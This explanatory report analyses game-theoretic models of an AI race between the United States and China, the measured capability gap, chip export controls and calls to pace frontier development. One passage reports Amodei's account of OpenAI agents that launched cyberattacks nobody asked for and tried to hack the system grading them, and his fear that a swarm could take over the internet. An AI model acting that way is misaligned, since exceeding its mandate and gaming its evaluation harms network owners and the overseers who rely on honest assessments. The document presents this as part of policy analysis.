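Roussel and colleagues treat the type of game as something to calculate. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is 0 when the states are equal
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (a safe loss is as good as a safe win) to 1 (winner takes all)
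- the cost of losing control, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe win
- technological uncertainty, σ
- the safety level, s, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 on its rival. If the two start out equal and σ = 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In the formula, however, one state always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects the outcome, like the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness.

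A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. If r is the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

The next table gives the payoffs for two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
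| Pause while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 5, a state does better by matching its rival's choice to pause or race, so the game is a trust dilemma. When C is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, because the state that pauses still wins 18% of the time, and those wins are safe.

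Two thresholds separate the games. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A state should pause in reply to a pause if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues call this the cooperation threshold. A state should pause even in reply to a race if C reaches the "unilateral break" threshold:

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

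For equal states, P is 0.5 and the thresholds are the same for both:

| W | σ | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

As in the earlier race models, a smaller winner's advantage and more luck both favor caution. With σ = 0.2, a state that races alone wins 68% of the time instead of 82%.

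Roussel and colleagues name the three results in the table Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A fourth, Subversion, arises only when the states are unequal. For example, suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so that it wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because it would otherwise have little chance of winning. The leader still wins 62% of the time. If C is below that range, both states race, and if it is above, both pause.

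The trust dilemma does not occur with a gap of 0.2. By the model's formulas, it occurs only when the gap is below about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing alone. So if one country has a clear lead, the choice may not be between the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma.

Preemption is not always a prisoner's dilemma either. With a gap of 0.1 and C = 1, the leader would pause if the laggard did. But the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader's best reply is to race too. In that case, an agreement would have to change only the laggard's incentives.

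Allowing C to exceed 1 is mostly a change of scale from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, though Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure. In Roussel and colleagues' notation, Armstrong and colleagues' enmity equals W/(1 + C). With equal states and σ = 0.1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when enmity is above 0.39 and a trust dilemma when it is between 0.10 and 0.39. Below 0.10, pausing is always better. So a government with an enmity of 0.1, for which extinction is ten times as bad as defeat, would only just pause on its own. The two models differ mainly in that Roussel and colleagues add luck and allow only two levels of safety.

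### Where the 15% comes from

The safety level of 0.85 means a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues call this estimate evidence-based and cite several surveys. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. Among more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. In an older survey, the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%.

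The 15% lies between the lowest and highest of these figures but isn't calculated from them. The surveys also asked how advanced AI might turn out, while the model requires an estimate of the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. Roussel and colleagues set the risk after a pause at zero, which no survey supports. They acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain.

The choice of 15% matters because the same number sets both the risk and the speed a state gains by racing, so a riskier race is always a faster one. The table below shows how the two thresholds change with the risk, for equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The middle column follows the published model, and the last column keeps the gain in speed at 0.15.

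| Risk if the winner raced | Speed rises with risk | Speed stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

In the published model, a higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but makes a state less willing to pause alone, because a racing rival would be much faster. If speed stays the same, a higher risk favors both kinds of pause. Two states with C = 5 would then be in a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 5% and a trust dilemma at 15%, and at 30% each would pause on its own. Governments could therefore agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about which game they are in.

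### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They work at RAND, the American research organization where two mathematicians developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. They study the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

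Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. It gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost, c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

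(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and otherwise a coordination game, with the same structure as a trust dilemma.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%, the left side is 2.4. When c is 1, a country gets 6 if both choose the baseline and 7.4 if it accelerates alone, so it is tempted to accelerate. When c is 4, accelerating alone brings 4.4, which is less than 6, so the outcome where both choose the baseline is stable. But if its rival accelerates, a country gets −0.4 by staying at the baseline and 2 by accelerating too.

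In the RAND model, racing is the best reply to racing at every value of c. This is its main difference from Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause alone. The RAND model assumes that if either country is reckless, both suffer the full harm, even if the cautious country builds AGI first, so neither can make itself safer by being cautious alone. That assumption is closer to the truth if a rival's tests or theft of technology can also cause a disaster. If only the finished AGI is dangerous, a cautious winner prevents the disaster, and Roussel and colleagues' assumption is better.

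Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn money from AI before AGI arrives. In one version, each country chooses a strategy and keeps it until then. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round. With c = 4, mutual caution survives only if accelerating alone earns at most 0.4 more per round than caution. Profits unrelated to AGI can therefore undo a stable agreement. They can also make caution stable. With c = 1, this happens if caution earns at least 0.35 more per round than accelerating alone, for example because customers prefer reliable products.

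Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds a third option, sabotage. It finds that mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that in a single round both countries sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes worsens the outcome. Cooperation could become possible once the model includes existential risks that build up over time. In Root's model, as in the others, cooperation depends on how much the players fear a shared disaster.

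### What the models leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way, and Roussel and colleagues give both the same C. Suppose instead that, in Roussel and colleagues' example of equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, one country has a C of 5 and the other a C of 1. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state would gladly have paused, but its best reply is to race too, so the less worried state decides the outcome. Even if both had a C of 5, they would race if each wrongly believed that the other's was 1.

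Two rival states may also each believe they are the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Tan considers a state that thinks it has a better chance than its rival of keeping control. If it puts its own chance at 50% and the rival's at 40%, the advantage of going first in the earlier example rises from 40 to 140, or to 1,040 if ruin is ten times worse. Fear of catastrophe, which did not affect the decision when both had the same chance, now gives the state a reason to go faster. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning among the people who run AI companies and say they must lead because others would be less safe.

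Restraint also means different things in different models. In the LessWrong post, neither side builds superintelligence, and the world stays as it is. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Abraham and colleagues, someone still wins after both hold back, so what they call a pause or a baseline is closer to a careful race than to a lasting moratorium. That makes restraint hard to accept for a state that is behind. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model has a 12% chance of winning if both pause. A lasting moratorium would keep it from losing but would also delay the benefits of superintelligence for everyone, a drawback that neither model includes.

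Roussel and colleagues admit that treating a country as one decision-maker hides many smaller contests within it. An American president faces elections every four years and may prefer a short-term gain to a policy that serves the country better over decades. Companies also have their own incentives, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market is large enough, firms race to AGI even though they expect to lose by achieving it. Their government could be in a trust dilemma with China while its companies were in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma with one another. It would then have to restrain the companies before it could offer China anything.

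In most of these models, the race ends when one side succeeds, but Roussel and colleagues note that the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. Whether that matters depends on what the winner's AI can do. The LessWrong post assumes that the first superintelligence can stop or defeat any later one. In a reply to a comment, its author concedes that without this assumption, pausing could be the best choice even against a rival that races. Suppose both sides' systems are equally likely to escape control, and either escape would be disastrous. Building a second superintelligence would then add a second chance of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state with the post's payoffs should pause unilaterally once the risk for each system exceeds about 11%.

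## How much would the winner gain, and how close is China?

A state gains less by building superintelligence first if that system cannot stop later ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner took the opposite view in 2024, arguing for racing because superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". On this view, AI that could do most human work would speed up science and industry, and the country with much better technology would soon have much better weapons. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and thought the survival of the free world was at stake.

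He also argued that an American lead would make AI safer. A country with a "healthy lead" could give up part of it to spend more time on safety, which a country in a close race could not do. The leading country could then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

Many American leaders make similar arguments. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

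Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has defended the US lead on narrower grounds. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called it the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. His argument requires only that defenders have better tools than attackers, not that anyone dominate the world.

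### Four assumptions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- A state that controls AGI before its competitors gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
- Every other country's security depends on which state gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not target arguments like Bessent's, because those arguments do not depend on a decisive advantage. They first accept all four assumptions and argue that racing would still be a mistake, then question whether AGI would give a decisive advantage and whether rivals are racing. The table shows how they adjust a state's payoffs.

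| | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. The bottom row is a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size, and by that standard the third row still favors racing. A state does better by racing if its rival races, and equally well either way if its rival holds back. Their conclusion therefore depends on the last step, which assumes that two states that hold back will also work together on safety and checks.

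The paper could have avoided this by treating the dangers more consistently. It lowers the payoff when both states race but not when one races alone, although a lone racer also cuts corners. If it lowered the payoff for racing alone by 1 too, the third row would already be a trust dilemma.

### The dangers of a race

Katzke and Futerman warn of war, an AI that escapes control, and a takeover by the people who control AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two slower dangers. A series of disruptions could weaken societies until they collapse, or competitive pressure could lead people to gradually hand control to AI. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend would prevent only an AI's escape, so a country that used its lead for such work would still face the other four.

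Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing gives researchers less time with each model. If a race doubles the pace of development, models that would have been the best available for 12 months are out of date after six. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which helps little if competition prevents the developer from stopping. Laws and treaties also take time, however good the models are. These arguments are plausible, but they are not backed by data on how much safety research depends on time and how much on better models.

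In October 2026 the two philosophers and Matthew Rendall published *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which sorts the dangers into losing the race, war and loss of control. It criticizes Aschenbrenner's plan in particular for assuming that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that an American government would use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

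Rendall and his coauthors are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centers over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a smaller shift in power than the one Aschenbrenner predicts. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

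### Would AGI be decisive?

The assumption that AGI is coming soon has become easier to defend since Aschenbrenner wrote. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived. AI systems also write much of the code for new AI systems, which could be the start of an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI rapidly improves itself.

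A decisive advantage is much less certain. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it corresponds to a winner's advantage close to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a country with very advanced AI might dominate one with today's AI, but they argue that its rival would probably have AI only slightly worse than its own. If AI capability comes in levels, a state with level 30 AI might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

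History gives this view some support. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe concluded from earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and factories take time to build them. James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures a state could take to protect its nuclear weapons. But past technologies did not improve themselves, so the historical evidence is weakest for self-improving AI, the case that worries Aschenbrenner most.

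Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no state would have the advantage. That risk lowers the expected gain from winning but does not necessarily make it small. A government that thought it had a good chance of keeping control could still find the gain worth the risk.

The claim that a democratic winner would be safer is even harder to test, because no state has ever had such power. *Triple Risk* calls the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable but, like Katzke and Futerman, warns that the United States could also become a dictatorship.

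### Are the two countries racing?

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way. Their evidence was that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many of their best models. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh found that neither Chinese public statements nor the available evidence on investment showed China pursuing such a race. If that is right, an American decision to race could start a race that was not already under way.

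*Triple Risk* adds that the United States has not raced consistently either, because it repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. The government tightened the controls a month after the paper appeared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one whose two priorities are trying to slow down competitors and avoiding limits on its own AI development. They leave open what a state should do if its rival will race whatever happens.

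### The gap in months

Unlike missiles, AI capabilities are hard to count, and *Triple Risk* warns that two governments could disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war. Measurements of the capability gap already vary widely.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Its comparison of American and Chinese models runs to December 2025, and another, from May 2026, compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested a leading one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in several fields. Britain's AI Security Institute measured how good such models are at hacking, and Clark (2026) quotes its results in *Import AI 465*. Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. They include one from analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence,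 reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and a later one in the state-run newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
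| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, in Clark | Hacking skills of two open-weight models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews.com | Chinese and American models, June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | Top Chinese and American models, October 2026 | About 3% |

Percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. If one model gets 96 questions out of 100 right and another gets 93, the second scores 3% lower but makes 75% more mistakes. This may partly explain why Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely" while CAISI measured an eight-month gap. The AI Index also says that benchmarks face growing questions about their reliability.

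How close China appears also depends on the test. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, beat the leading American models in a public ranking for designing web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the race overnight. Moonshot's own results were more modest. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

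A week after the announcement, CAISI (2026) and the AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking skills. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it could solve some long hacking tasks that no publicly tested model had solved by the end of 2025. Closed models first solved those tasks in early 2026.

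The gap may now be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. The 2026 estimates given in months range from four to nine. They compare released models, so the true gap is larger if American laboratories hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese laboratories do.

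Whether that is a big lead depends on how much time a developer saves by neglecting safety. Skipping safety work would not let China close a seven-month American lead if it saved three months, but easily would if it saved two years. A seven-month lead might therefore leave enough time to test one model thoroughly, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but not for a long pause.

Faster progress would also make the same lead worth more. The four-month gap Epoch AI reported in early 2026 equaled 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. If AI began to improve three times as fast, a rival four months behind would be 24 points behind.

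### How a lead shrinks

A follower can catch up with fewer resources than a leader needs to advance. When a company releases an open-weight model, its competitors can study and build on it without repeating the original training. This spreads progress quickly among Chinese developers and makes it available to American ones too, but it does little to help Chinese developers close the gap with American laboratories that keep their best models closed.

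A follower can use distillation, which means sending many questions to a rival's public model and training its own model to imitate the answers. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. The article suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. An imitator might do badly at hacking because public versions of American models have safeguards against helping hackers, which would leave it few answers on the subject to learn from. But a company that had put less work into hacking skills would get the same results.

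Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but gives it no direct way to overtake, because distillation requires a better model to copy. Stealing the leader's model weights would be faster, since the follower would then have the model itself, and the leader's spending would have funded both sides' progress. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

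### Export controls

The gap in chips appears to be much larger than the gap in models. In November 2026 Bessent said that China was trying to build its own AI chips but was "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. He gave no figures, and his department had just helped write new chip restrictions, so he had reason to present them as effective. If he is right, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier even though China's own chips are much worse. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes their progress to a more efficient approach to building models. Chinese companies have also bought American chips and rented computing power in other countries.

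The Commerce Department's new rule aims to restrict that access. Its export office, BIS (2026), presented it as a rule on "super intelligence" technology, the Trump administration's name for advanced AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips, anywhere in the world, to data centers that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.
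- Data centers that already provide such services must get a license within 90 days or risk losing access to future exports.
- Sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a license, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers, because the government sees a risk that the chips will end up in China.

The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is still the best AI chip that China can buy with a license. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

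The rule took effect on November 19, the day President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also called for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the rule as a test of a fragile détente.

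Export controls can make the race safer if both states would otherwise have raced, and more dangerous if both would otherwise have paused. In Roussel and colleagues' trust dilemma, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a loss of control twice as bad as a safe win is good, two equal states may both pause, with no risk of catastrophe, or both race, with a risk of 15%. If export controls give one of them a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses, but the laggard races and wins 38% of the time, so the risk is about 6%.

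This calculation leaves out the effect on trust. If the Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to keep China down, it will be less likely to believe American promises of restraint. It will also put more money into Chinese chips, which would weaken the controls over time. The few orders for the H200 suggest that some of this is already happening, though the license conditions may also have deterred buyers.

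The United States could instead offer to relax the controls in return for restraint that it can verify. The H200 is a poor bargaining tool because Chinese demand for it is weak. China's protests over remote access suggest that it wants the best American chips much more, but those chips would also do the most to close the gap. China also could not count on the offer to last. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system. The Trump administration later approved H200 sales, and in November 2026 it formally scrapped most of Biden's system while adding new restrictions. These reversals give Chinese companies good reason to keep developing their own chips whatever Washington offers.

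## Can restraint last when each side can respond to the other?

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once, so neither can punish the other for breaking a promise. Real rivals choose repeatedly, so if China saw the United States speed up, it could speed up too. An American government that expected this might decide that a brief advantage was not worth a race.

Repetition can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used at the start, a state gets 1 from mutual restraint, 1.5 from racing alone and 0 from a mutual race. Suppose the two states play this game every year, and each shows restraint until the other races, then races forever. A state that breaks the truce gets 1.5 in the first year and 0 after that, while a state that keeps it gets 1 every year. If a payoff next year counts for a fraction δ of the same payoff now, keeping the truce is worth 1/(1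 − δ). Breaking it does not pay as long as

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, or δ ≥ 1/3.

So even impatient states could hold back if each would discover the other's breach within a year. If discovery took two years, a state that cheated would collect 1.5 in both years, and δ would have to be at least 58%. If it took three years, δ would have to be at least 69%.

The threat to respond fails if one side can win the race for good with a single breach, because the other side then has no later round in which to respond. Racing every year also remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

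### The call to pace the frontier

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a number that later rose to 1,386. In the letter, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Fortune (2026) pointed out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

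OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that people building AI increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down first. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thought the letter far too mild about that danger.

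Anthropic's Dario Amodei had signed the letter, and in September he went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress now. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

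He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan does not involve halting the training of new models. It has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
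- Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX all spoke in favor of pacing.

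In November, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted Washington to keep its export controls while coordinating with Beijing. In December, Betz (2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it was global and verifiable and included China. The two positions are compatible if he thinks nobody can meet that condition yet.

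Some critics distrusted those calling for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Others, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

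The Chinese government objected to a different part of the essay, in which Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and that the United States should keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman called for all parties to work together and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump also played down calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins."

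Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also kept China from getting the best chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds Amodei's claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage Amodei wants. These questions matter for any plan that depends on reciprocity, because a country that is behind has little reason to slow down if the plan is meant to keep it there. The Washington think tank IFP has proposed a smaller step that avoids the question of who leads. It recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

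### When rivals would pace themselves

The debate prompted economists Drew Fudenberg, of MIT, and Andrew Koh, of Columbia University, to ask when companies would pace themselves without government intervention. Their paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1.

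There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, both face a hazard, λ, which is the rate at which a disaster that ends both firms' profits might strike. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because a model that is already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up. Until a disaster, a firm with capability A earns profits at the rate

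exp(αA − βB),

where B is its rival's capability and α is larger than β. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but equal progress by both makes both richer.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they face the hazard. If both pace, they develop at speed g and stay on the threshold, so their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), without risk. If r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, the two paths are worth these multiples of current yearly profit:

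racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good for both if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

For example, if g is 0.5, α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, pacing lowers the firms' growth by 5 percentage points a year, so it is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 5% a year. With a hazard of 7% and a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing is worth 8.3 years.

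A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps gaining on it. It loses growth of (1 − g)α, or 10 percentage points in the example. These two costs, of slowing together and of slowing alone, are also the cutoffs between the model's three regions:

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
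| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% | Only pacing |

The middle region resembles a trust dilemma. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, the rival never slows down, and a leader that slows until the rival catches up gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. The loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the race going. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never will, because the time without danger is worth more than the ground it loses.

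The firms can also sustain pacing with a threat, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that if either breaks away, both will race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, and it works whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. But the basic model assumes that each firm sees exactly what the other is doing. Between states, a false report of a breach could set off the permanent race that the threat was meant to prevent.

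Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it lets firms that pace move almost as fast as firms that race. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 2% and 4%. Better safety also makes racing less dangerous, which could encourage it, but the effect on growth is stronger.

Automated AI research could have the opposite effect. If full speed doubled while the safety threshold rose no faster than before, the cutoffs in the example would go up to 15% and 30%. Even if safety research also doubled in speed, they would be 10% and 20%. The acceleration that worries Amodei would therefore make restraint harder to sustain, unless it also made racing much more dangerous.

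Starting early also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader far above the threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be unsafe in the meantime. A leader close to the threshold stops or slows down, and the follower races until the two are level. Applied to states, this would mean the United States holding back while China caught up. Amodei, by contrast, expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve the American lead, which it would be harder to persuade Beijing to accept.

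The two economists model the players as profit-maximizing firms and say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so players who also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily. But the model's race has no finish line, and a lead never lets a firm shut out its rival, so the model omits the main reason to race for a government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage.

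### Hidden models

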